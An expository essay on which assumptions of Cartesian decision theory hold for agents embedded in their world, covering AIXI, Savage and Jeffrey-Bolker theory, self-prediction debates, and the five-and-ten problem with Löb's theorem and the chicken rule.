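# Which parts of Cartesian decision theory survive when the agent is part of its world

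## The Cartesian framework and its nine assumptions

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how an agent should choose among available acts. In its standard models, the agent is separate from the world. The agent's acts affect the world, the consequences come back to the agent, and nothing else passes between them. Researchers call such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes' division of mind from body, or "dualistic" or "decoupled". Real agents, such as people, animals and programs running on chips, don't fit these models because they are physical parts of the world they reason about. Researchers call them embedded agents, or "naturalized" agents in older papers. A small research field studies how much of decision theory still holds for them.

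### From one choice to a lifetime of choices

The simplest case is a single choice in a world whose workings the agent knows. The agent has a list of acts, $A$. Each act $a$ comes with a probability distribution $P_a$ over outcomes $e$, and a utility function $u$ gives every outcome a number for how good it is. The agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

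$$\underset{a \in A}{\arg\max} \sum_{e} P_a(e)\,u(e)$$

Argmax returns the option with the highest score under a given function. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call the rule Savage decision theory, after the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived expected utility from axioms about preference.

The subscript in $P_a$ matters because the probability of an outcome can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so decides not to study. He ignores that his chance of passing depends on whether he studies. Suppose passing is worth 10, the effort of studying is worth −2, and studying raises the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9. Then studying scores 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and not studying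 scores 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Usually the agent does not know which world it is in. A Bayesian agent then keeps a set of candidate worlds, its hypothesis class, and gives each candidate $\nu$ a starting weight, its prior probability. It predicts with the weighted average of all the candidates, which is a Bayesian mixture:

$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Here $h$ is the history of acts and percepts so far, and $e$ now stands for the next percept, which is what the agent receives at one step (usually an observation and a reward). After each percept, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave the percept, then rescales the weights so they add up to one.

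For example, a lever might always pay 1 in world A, but in world B pay 1 half the time and otherwise nothing. The agent starts by giving the two worlds equal weight, so it predicts a payment with probability 0.75. If the lever pays, the weight of world A rises to 2/3 and the predicted probability of payment on the next pull rises to 5/6. If the lever does not pay, the agent rules out world A.

The agent also has to plan, because a choice made now affects what it can learn and do later. With a fixed last step $m$, it can plan by backward induction. It first finds the best act at step $m$ for every history that could lead up to that step, and the value of each history given that act. It then uses these values to find the best acts at step $m-1$, and continues back to the present. The result is a policy, a rule that gives a choice for every history the agent might observe.

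Suppose a button next to the lever pays 0.76 for certain. With one step left, the agent should press the button, because the lever's expected payment is only 0.75. With two steps left, it should pull the lever first. If the lever pays, the agent can pull it again with an expected payment of 5/6, and if it doesn't, the agent can press the button. This plan has an expected value of 1.565, compared with 1.52 for pressing the button twice. The agent explores without any bonus for curiosity because the plan's expected value already includes the benefit of learning from the first pull.

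### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, is the same scheme with the largest hypothesis class that a computer scientist would think of: every world that a program can generate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

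The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and each program $q$ stands for one possible world. Given the acts $a_1$ to $a_m$, the program prints observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum runs over all programs whose output matches both the percepts received so far and the future ones under consideration. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

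This weighting is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Soares (2015) argues for it in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* on the grounds that the number of possible explanations grows exponentially with their length, so any particular long explanation ought to have less probability than a short one.

The square bracket contains the total reward from the present step $k$ to the last step $m$. Sums and maxima alternate to its left. Each sum averages over what the world might send back, and each maximum picks the act the agent would then take, which is backward induction. The leftmost argmax returns the act to perform now. Learning needs no separate term, because the last sum excludes any program that would have output a different history. Noise needs no separate term either, because a random world is a mixture of deterministic ones.

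The agent's behavior also depends on $m$ being fixed. Soares describes an agent that instead always looks $h$ steps ahead, and a button that gives a reward of $-1$ when pressed, $+10$ after $h$ steps and $-100$ one step later. The loss always lies just past the agent's horizon, so the agent presses the button forever.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, weighted by the universal prior (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Another agent may well do better in a particular world. The result also nearly restates the definition of AIXI, since AIXI maximizes that average.

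No program can compute AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) splits the formula into planning (the alternating sums and maxima) and learning (the mixture over programs), then replaces each with an approximation a computer can run. Hutter reports that the resulting agent learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules.

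### Two readings of "if"

Savage's rule takes $P_a$, the probability of each outcome if the agent does $a$, as given. Once the agent is part of the world, it is no longer obvious what that "if" means. Everitt and his co-authors model this with a state $s$ of the world that is hidden from the agent and may influence both its act and the outcome. In their example, looking at cat pictures may be a way to procrastinate and also evidence that the air in the room is bad. Philosophers have two main rules for such cases.

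Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the expected utility conditional on their being done:

$$\underset{a}{\arg\max} \sum_e P(e \mid a)\,u(e)$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause:

$$\underset{a}{\arg\max} \sum_e P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(e)$$

The operator $\mathrm{do}(a)$ sets the act directly and cuts every influence that normally leads to it. In practice, EDT and CDT differ only in how they weigh hidden states. EDT uses $P(s \mid a)$, which treats the act as evidence about the state, while CDT uses $P(s)$. If nothing in the hidden state bears on the act, the two probabilities are equal and the rules agree, so someone writing a chess program never has to choose between them.

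A third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision algorithm, wherever that algorithm is run or predicted. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) presents all three rules as ways of maximizing expected utility that differ only in how they interpret the hypothetical.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the contrast with two characters. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. AIXI is the mathematical theory of this kind of agent.

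Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed acts into, and her choice of act is one more fact about the world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She can change her own workings, for better or worse. She is also made of the same material as everything else, so parts of her may come to work against the whole. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these complications are entangled and do not divide the subject neatly.

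Demski and Garrabrant accept idealized theories that nobody can run, including AIXI. They object that AIXI gets its results by being much larger than the world it learns about. An embedded agent like Emmy faces several problems that differ in kind from the one AIXI solves, so a theory of Emmy would not just be a theory of AIXI with less memory.

### Where the question came from

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed models in which the agent is part of the computation that produces the world. In the most extreme of them, the agent is just some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Around the same time, writers on the forum LessWrong discussed the matter as "naturalized induction". Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, defines this as the problem of building a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it describes.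 Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (March 2014) criticizes AIXI on these grounds.

Soares stated the problem more formally a year later at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Hutter's model, he wrote, the agent and the world interact only through two channels, one for sensory data and one for motor signals. In his "Heating Up game", an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or run a very long computation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward therefore depends on how hard the agent thinks as well as on what it does, and no program that receives only the agent's acts can represent that.

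Demski and Garrabrant, at the same institute, then grouped these puzzles under the name "embedded agency". "Embedded" replaced "naturalized" partly because computer scientists kept asking what the older word meant. A program without a robot body is still embedded, because it runs on hardware that is part of the world. LessWrong describes embedded agency as not yet "a fully formalized research agenda", but parts of it now have a good deal of mathematics.

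Much of the recent work comes from the AIXI tradition itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try the most direct change to AIXI, which is to apply a universal prior to acts and percepts together, and prove where it goes wrong. A group at Google has gone further. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace the mixture over environments with a mixture over "universes" that contain the agent, so that the agent predicts its own acts as well as its percepts. Genewein and colleagues count AIXI's inability to see itself as embedded among the theory's known shortcomings, and credit the Google group with an extension that addresses it. (These judgements are not independent, as Hutter is a co-author of all three papers.)

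Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a different approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of naturalized induction that uses sets of probability distributions where Bayesians use a single one. Kosoy explains it in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *14* (2022). Newer papers continue both lines of work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the infra-Bayesian approach to learning agents. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) treats agent and environment as one process, in which two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same probabilities for all future acts and observations.

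### The nine assumptions

The Cartesian framework bundles together at least nine assumptions. Most have a visible place in the formulas above.

1. Acts lie outside the agent's beliefs. The agent has probabilities for what the world will do and none for what it will do itself; in the Bayesian mixture, percepts shift the weights and acts never do.
2. The outcome is a function of the act, and the function has a value for every act on the list, including those the agent will not take. AIXI can run each program $q$ on any sequence of acts whatever.
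3. An act matters only through what it causes. If something elsewhere in the world mirrors or predicts the agent's choice, that makes no difference to how the agent should rank its acts.
4. The best act and the best policy agree. An agent that picks the best act at each point, given what it has seen by then, does what the best policy chosen in advance would have told it to do.
5. The true world is among the hypotheses. It has positive weight in the prior, a condition known as a grain of truth, and the standard proofs that a Bayesian agent's predictions become accurate rely on it.
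6. Thinking is free and complete. The agent sees every logical consequence of its beliefs at once, and the search through all programs and all futures costs it no time, energy or heat.
7. The agent's program, inputs and score are out of the world's reach. The world can send percepts, but it cannot rewrite the rule by which the agent chooses, tamper with the senses or alter the count of rewards.
8. The agent can rely on its later self. The maxima further to the right in AIXI's formula stand for choices that a future agent will make, and the formula takes for granted that this agent will pursue the same total and reason just as well.
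9. The boundary between agent and world is given. Before the theory starts, somebody has already settled which events are acts, which are percepts, and which part of the world is the agent.

Each assumption gets one of three verdicts for an embedded agent, meaning one that is part of its world. It survives if it can hold as stated for such an agent, despite an apparent counterexample. It survives with a repair if it breaks as stated but a known, precise replacement does the same job in the theory with a specific drawback, such as a weaker guarantee or a restriction on the worlds the agent may face. It fails if it breaks and no known replacement does that job. A verdict of failure reflects the mathematics available in late 2026, and a new construction could overturn it. A repair may be uncomputable, since AIXI is too, but the uncomputability counts as a drawback.

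## Beliefs about one's own acts: Savage against Jeffrey

The expected utility rule takes an agent's probabilities and utilities as given. Savage started with only the agent's preferences and proved that if they are orderly enough, the agent acts as if it had both. Many economists regard his theorem as the main justification for the rule. The theorem depends on the first Cartesian assumption, because Savage's agent has beliefs about the world but none about its own acts.

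### Savage's theorem

Savage distinguishes states, consequences and acts. States are features of the world that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control. Consequences are the things the agent cares about. An act is a function from states to consequences. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella is the function that gives a wet walk if it rains and a pleasant one if it doesn't. The agent's preferences are a ranking of acts.

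The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists six axioms for this ranking. It must be complete and transitive. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state must not affect which of them the agent prefers (the "sure-thing principle"). The value of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it occurs, and the size of a prize must not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. The agent must prefer some act to another, and it must be possible to divide the states into events as improbable as one likes.

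If an agent's preferences satisfy all six, there is exactly one probability function $P$ over states, and a utility function $u$ that is unique apart from its zero and its unit, such that the agent prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) > \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

Savage infers a person's probabilities from their preferences between bets. If they would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, he concludes that they think heads more likely.

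To make this work, Savage needs a very long list of acts. Suppose somebody is about to toss a coin and offers the agent one free ticket, which pays a dollar either on heads or on tails, as the agent chooses. The states are heads and tails. The agent cares about three consequences: getting a dollar, getting nothing, and a nuclear war. Three possible consequences in each of two states make nine functions:

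| | Tails: a dollar | Tails: nothing | Tails: war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: a dollar | A dollar either way | Take the heads ticket | Tails starts a war |
| Heads: nothing | Take the tails ticket | Take no ticket | Tails starts a war |
| Heads: war | Heads starts a war | Heads starts a war | War either way |

The agent can perform three of these nine acts. A fourth pays a dollar however the coin lands, but nobody is offering it. The other five involve nuclear war, one of them for certain and four only if the coin lands a particular way. Savage's agent must rank all nine, because his theorem assumes that the ranking covers every function from states to consequences. Philosophers call this the rectangular field assumption. Ten states and ten consequences already give ten billion acts, and the full theorem needs infinitely many states.

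The proof relies on the impossible acts. If the agent prefers the heads ticket to the tails ticket, the axiom about prizes requires it also to prefer "nothing on heads, war on tails" to "war on heads, nothing on tails". Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed the main alternative to Savage's theory, objected that an agent could take such an act seriously only by changing its mind about what causes wars, which would change the beliefs the procedure is meant to measure.

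The assumption also conflicts with another of Savage's axioms, which requires that the value of a consequence not depend on the state. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so to satisfy this axiom the consequence has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But then some act on the list must produce lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Describing the consequences more carefully adds more of these contradictory acts.

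### Richness and austerity

*Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) sets two requirements for a theory whose agent sees itself as part of nature. Richness requires the model to include everything the agent reasons about, including itself, and to treat the agent's beliefs about itself like any other beliefs. Austerity requires the model to leave out whatever the agent is certain is impossible. Both depend on what the agent believes rather than on what is true, so an agent that believes in ghosts may have ghosts in its model. Herrmann and a co-author later named this view in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*.

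Savage's theory fails austerity because of the six impossible acts in the table. It fails richness because $P$ assigns probabilities only to sets of states. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, explains why this gap is hard to close. Heads is compatible with both taking and refusing the heads ticket, and so is tails, so no set of states amounts to "I take the heads ticket", and that proposition has no probability. Many consequences lack probabilities for the same reason. For example, "I will eat dinner tomorrow" has no probability if whether the agent eats dinner depends on the agent.

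Later theorems need fewer impossible acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that essentially the same result needs only two constant acts, each with a single consequence across all states, whereas Savage has one for each consequence. This helps with austerity but not with richness. As Elliott points out, the gap appears if even one state is compatible both with doing something and with not doing it. If every state settled what the agent did, comparing its acts would be pointless.

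### One algebra for everything

In Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized in the 1960s, the agent's beliefs and preferences both apply to one kind of object, propositions, such as "it rains", "I take the heads ticket" and "I take the heads ticket and it rains". The propositions form an algebra, so combining them with "not", "and" or "or" gives another proposition that the agent can consider. Every proposition except the contradictory one has a probability above zero and a desirability $U$. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

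If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U(A \vee B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with a swim that might end in cramp. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.19 to swimming without cramp, which is worth 10, and 0.01 to swimming with cramp, which is worth −50. Then the swim has a desirability of (1.9 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 7. The denominator, 0.2, is the agent's probability that it will swim, and Savage's theory does not include such a probability. Swimming with cramp divides further into drowning and not drowning. In Bolker's version, every proposition divides further in this way, so there are no final consequences whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs.

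The main axiom, averaging, requires that if the agent prefers $A$ to $B$, and they cannot both be true, then "A or B" ranks between them. Someone who would rather visit one museum than another should rank the news "you are going to one of the two" between news of the better museum and news of the worse one. A second axiom, impartiality, plays the role of Savage's axiom about prizes. If $A$ and $B$ are equally good and $C$ is better or worse, then "A or C" is as good as "B or C" only when $A$ and $B$ are equally probable. The axiom requires this test of equal probability to give the same result for every such $C$.

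Because propositions keep their own probabilities in Jeffrey's theory, the agent never has to imagine a coin toss that causes a war. As a result, a preference between two outcomes can reverse when each is joined by "or" to a third. Suppose a war next week has probability 0.001 and is worth −1000, fine weather without war has probability 0.5 and is worth 10, and a surprise gift of a billion dollars has probability 0.000001 and is worth 100. The agent prefers the billion to fine weather, but prefers "war or fine weather" to "war or a billion dollars". The first is worth about 8, because it almost certainly means fine weather, and the second is worth about −999, because it almost certainly means war. In Savage's theory, replacing fine weather with the billion in a gamble always improves the gamble, because the coin fixes the probabilities.

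### What the agent's preferences no longer reveal

The main price is that preferences no longer determine the agent's probabilities. Set the zero of desirability at the agent's overall expectation. Bolker proved that the following probabilities and desirabilities then give exactly the same preferences as the original ones, for any number $c$ that keeps $1 + c\,U(A)$ positive for every proposition:

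$$P'(A) = P(A)\,(1 + c\,U(A)) \qquad U'(A) = \frac{U(A)}{1 + c\,U(A)}$$

For example, suppose an agent expects either good news or bad news, and nothing it can consider is better than 1 or worse than −1. Taking $c$ as 0, ½ and −½ gives three descriptions of it:

| $c$ | Probability of good news | Value of good news | Probability of bad news | Value of bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
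| ½ | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 | −2 |
| −½ | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.67 |

An optimist who dreads bad news has the same preferences as a pessimist who would be delighted by good news. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) note in *Notes to Decision Theory* that preferences don't even determine which of two propositions the agent thinks more likely.

There are two known ways to restore uniqueness. The first is to assume that desirability has no upper or lower limit, which forces $c = 0$ and fixes the probabilities. Broome remarks that nobody has explained intuitively what such preferences would be like. The second is to take as given, alongside the agent's preferences, some of its beliefs, such as which of two propositions it finds more probable. Herrmann assumes that some condition of this sort holds.

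An agent that ranks its acts by desirability ranks them the same way under all three descriptions, so the ambiguity doesn't affect its choices. It is a problem for an observer who wants to infer the agent's beliefs from its preferences. Savage's theory doesn't fully avoid this problem either. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that his probabilities are unique only on the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state, which his axioms don't imply. Without that assumption, infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences.

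Elliott raises a different objection. Savage's preferences are dispositions to choose, which an observer can in principle see, whereas Jeffrey's are attitudes to propositions in general, including many that nobody could choose to make true. Jeffrey's theory is therefore less useful to a philosopher who hopes to define belief in terms of behavior. The objection matters much less to a designer who gives an agent its probabilities directly, as Hutter does with AIXI.

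Jeffrey's framework also leaves the choice of decision rule open. Jeffrey himself recommended EDT, the rule of making the most desirable act proposition true. The decision theorist James Joyce showed how to define CDT on the same algebra by replacing ordinary conditional probabilities with causal ones. In a discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one of the paper's authors accepted that such additions may make the theory less austere but argued that it is still more austere than Savage's. Even if EDT turned out to be wrong, Broome would keep Jeffrey's theory as an account of how good it would be for something to be true, which may be a different question from whether to do it.

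### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

Some philosophers think Savage was right not to assign probabilities to acts. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it is absurd to have probabilities for things one can bring about as one pleases. Isaac Levi called the idea "deliberation crowds out prediction". Both start from the view that the odds at which a person will bet on something reveal their probability for it.

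Spohn argues that bets on one's own acts don't reveal any such odds. Suppose act A is worth 5 to the agent and act B is worth 8. A bet on A with a net gain of 4 raises the value of A to 9, so the agent takes the bet and does A. The agent does this whether the bet costs 1 and returns 5 or costs 96 and returns 100. Since only the net gain matters, no particular odds express the agent's belief that it will do A.

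Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on the act that the agent already prefers. The agent will pay any price up to the full prize, since it can then perform the act and collect. If betting odds measure belief, the agent is certain that it will perform the act. In Levi's view, the alternative is then no longer an option for it. The only acts open to the agent are always those permitted by its theory of choice. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", since the theory never rules out an act that is open to the agent.

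Levi thinks that an agent cannot use probabilities for its own acts to calculate expected utilities and still have a choice to make. This makes them useless, in his view, though he does not think they are incoherent. He also defends Savage's three categories. On his reading, they only restrict which propositions get probabilities in a given decision, and an act in one decision can be a state in another.

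The usual reply is that betting odds are a bad measure of an agent's beliefs about its own acts. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, observes that the offer of a bet changes what the agent is likely to do. An agent that prefers B to A may think it unlikely that it will do A, but a bet that pays enough if it does A gives it a reason to do A. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, makes the same objection. Rabinowicz adds that Spohn's argument would also rule out probabilities for one's future acts, which those who accept the thesis usually allow.

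Elliott argues that the thesis implies strange changes in belief. He is confident today that he will choose a drink with caffeine tomorrow, and tomorrow evening he will be confident that he chose one. On Spohn's view, he must lose this belief when he chooses and then regain it, which no standard rule for updating beliefs allows. An agent can also have a belief that is useless in a decision. Savage's theory has no use for the agent's preferences about the weather, for example, but people still have them.

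There is a further difficulty, which seems to me the most serious for an embedded agent, and it comes from Spohn's own side.

Suppose an agent thinks it will eat dinner with probability 0.9 if it goes shopping and 0.1 if it doesn't. If its overall probability for dinner is 0.58, then its probability for going shopping must be 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Spohn concluded that an agent without probabilities for its acts must also lack them for everything that depends on those acts. A Cartesian agent can treat all of that as future output. But an embedded agent's acts also affect its hardware, its power supply and other things nearby, so it would have to suspend its beliefs about much of its surroundings whenever it made a decision.

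Part of Levi's argument survives these replies. Frederic Schick showed in 1979, without mentioning bets, that an agent that knows its own preferences and its own rule of choice can work out what it will do. Joyce answers, and Herrmann agrees, that the agent becomes certain only when deliberation ends. But Herrmann rejects Joyce and Hájek's further claim that an act can still be open to an agent that is certain it won't perform it. That claim violates austerity, and in Jeffrey's theory the desirability of an act with probability zero is undefined. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, thinks that Hájek's rebuttal misses the most plausible version of the thesis, which concerns how a deliberating agent should treat evidence about what it is likely to do. A runner deciding whether to enter a marathon may have good evidence that she would drop out, and it isn't obvious how much weight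 she should give that evidence.

### What the agent controls

In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition the agent can make true, but the theory includes no account of how the agent recognizes one. "I take the heads ticket" and "it rains" both have a probability and a desirability, so someone outside the theory has to supply the list of options, as in Savage's. Herrmann considers this the main remaining failure of richness.

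His proposal is that an agent sees something as under its control if its probability follows its desirability. Take a set of alternatives $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, exactly one of which will come true. The agent has full control over them, in its own eyes, if for each $A_i$ there is some $E_i$ it might learn such that

$$U(A_i \mid E_i) > U(A_j \mid E_i) \ \text{ for all } j \neq i, \qquad P(A_i \mid \text{the agent learns } E_i) = 1$$

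and if nothing it might learn would make an alternative the best without also making it certain. In Herrmann's example, the titan Hyperion wants to fight Apollo, but not if Apollo's sister Artemis joins in. If Hyperion is sure that he won't fight should he learn that Artemis is coming, and sure that he will fight if he learns nothing, then he regards the fight as up to him. Rain is different, because learning that the garden needs water doesn't make rain any likelier. For partial control, Herrmann requires only that learning $E_i$ makes $A_i$ more probable than the mere truth of $E_i$ does.

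Herrmann leaves open whether passing this test is enough for control, and there is reason to doubt it. If a patient's doctor sees every medical test result when the patient does and always prescribes the better treatment, the patient's probabilities for the treatments follow their desirability perfectly, but the doctor makes the decision. Herrmann suggests that causal probabilities might strengthen the test, though he has not worked out the details. He also accepts that his agent never knows everything relevant while still being able to go either way.

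Assumption 1 survives in modified form. An embedded agent with no beliefs about its own acts would also have to give up many of its other beliefs, but Bolker's theorem justifies maximizing expected utility for an agent that assigns probabilities to its own acts. The drawbacks are that the agent's preferences no longer determine those probabilities, and that somebody still has to tell it which propositions are its options.

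## Comparing acts one will not take: the five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the ten. Under the second assumption, a Cartesian agent can compare the payoffs of the two acts. An embedded agent has only a description of the world, and the description includes the agent. If the world is deterministic and the agent understands it well enough, the agent can work out which bill it will take. It then has to make sense of what would happen if it took the other one.

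In Jeffrey's theory, the natural method is to compare the expected money conditional on each act. But suppose the agent is certain that it won't take the ten. Then for any outcome $B$,

$$P(B \mid \text{ten}) = \frac{P(B \text{ and ten})}{P(\text{ten})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code can't easily avoid this. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including the fact that a deterministic program produces a particular output.

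An undefined value at least shows that something has gone wrong, but an agent that reasons by formal proof can get a definite value that leads it to take the five.

### The agent that takes the five

Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem with two short programs. The universe, $U$, pays out whatever the agent, $A$, takes:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent looks for proofs about what each act leads to:

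```
A():
    for a long time, look for proofs of sentences like
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10
    if one of the proofs has x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Each program can refer to its own source code and to the other's using quining, a standard programming trick. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs output.

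One would expect the agent to find no proof that the five is better, and so to take the ten. In fact, if the search is long enough, it takes the five. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P. With $\Box P$ for "P is provable", this is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

"If P is provable, then P" sounds harmless, since it expresses only confidence in the system's own proofs. But by Löb's theorem, the system can establish it only for statements that it can prove anyway. (The theorem also limits how far an agent can trust a later version of itself, which is the subject of a later section.)

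Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search finds the proof, in which $x = 5$ and $y = 0$, so the agent takes the five.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. In classical logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part is, so the second half of P is true too.
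4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the source code of the two programs, so the system can carry it out and prove "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent's mistake is to treat the "if" of classical logic as a statement of what would happen. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* calls this kind of error a spurious counterfactual, meaning an unduly low estimate of an act's value. The agent can prove the estimate only because it is self-fulfilling.

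Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, whereas this agent eventually stops searching. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version in 2019, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates. Roughly, suppose a system can verify that, for every large enough limit $k$, if a statement has a proof within that limit, it is true. Then, for every large enough $k$, such a proof exists. Nobody knows in general how large $k$ must be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P may have to be than the proof of "if P is provable, then P".

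Searching longer therefore leads the agent to a worse choice. After a short search it finds nothing and takes the ten by default, but after a long one it finds the proof and takes the five. Experience doesn't correct this, because an agent that always takes the five never sees that the ten is worth 10.

People make this choice easily. Someone who knows she will take the ten may believe something absurd about taking the five, perhaps that she would have to be blind to do it, but this does no harm because the five still looks worse. The agent's absurd belief is about the ten, and it makes the better option look worse. Demski and Garrabrant raise the problem because they think it shows that nobody can yet explain what people are doing when they compare their options, not because they expect intelligent machines to take the five.

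### The order of the search

The program above is somewhat rigged, since it takes the five if it finds a suitable proof and the ten otherwise. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what the two acts lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the better act. In this universe it would take the ten, because very short proofs show that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If a programmer rewrites $U$ as a complicated program that does the same thing, the agent may reach a spurious proof first.

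Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when this happens for a simple class of agents. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is the family of proposals that these algorithms came from.) The agent has a halting oracle, an idealized device that determines whether any given statement has a proof. For each act, the agent uses the oracle to check the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that the act provably leads to. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff.

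The agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it checks first for each act. It takes the five if it first checks whether the five gives 5 and whether the ten gives 0, but takes the ten if the first payoff it checks for the ten is 10.

The only search that guarantees the best act, whatever the true payoffs are, is one in which the agent asks about the best possible payoff first for every act. Suppose the proof system could prove that the agent won't take the ten. It could then also prove that taking the ten leads to the best possible payoff, since anything follows from a false assumption. The agent would find this second proof immediately and take the ten, so the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove that the agent won't take the ten, which the spurious argument requires.

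### Playing chicken with the universe

An earlier algorithm has the same safeguard as an explicit rule. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published it and credited the idea partly to Vladimir Nesov. The agent does the following:

1. If the system proves that the agent won't do some act, do that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that the act provably leads to.
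3. Do the act with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". In the five-and-ten problem, the system can prove from the universe's code alone that taking the ten gives 10. If it could also prove that taking the ten gives 0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. Step 1 would then make the agent take the ten, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So as long as the system proves only truths, there is no spurious proof, and the agent takes the ten without using step 1.

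The chicken rule prevents the agent from knowing what it will do. Levi claimed that deliberation crowds out prediction, and the rule builds a limited version of his claim into a program. The agent may have beliefs about its own acts, but it must not be able to rule any of them out. Benson-Tilsen calls this "crippling one's own self-knowledge" and considers it unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The agent also can't verify the argument for the rule, because the argument assumes that the agent's proof system proves only truths, and the system can't prove that about itself.

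The rule is harder to state for agents that use probabilities. The obvious version, which is to do any act that has probability zero, may give the acts only an infinitesimal probability in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements.

### Proof-based agents and fair problems

Later versions of the algorithm use provability logic, a logic for reasoning about what a system can prove. An algorithm can decide every statement in this logic, so the agent no longer needs an oracle. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the acts in turn and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default act. This procedure, called proof-based decision theory, has no explicit chicken rule, but starting with the best outcome has much the same effect.

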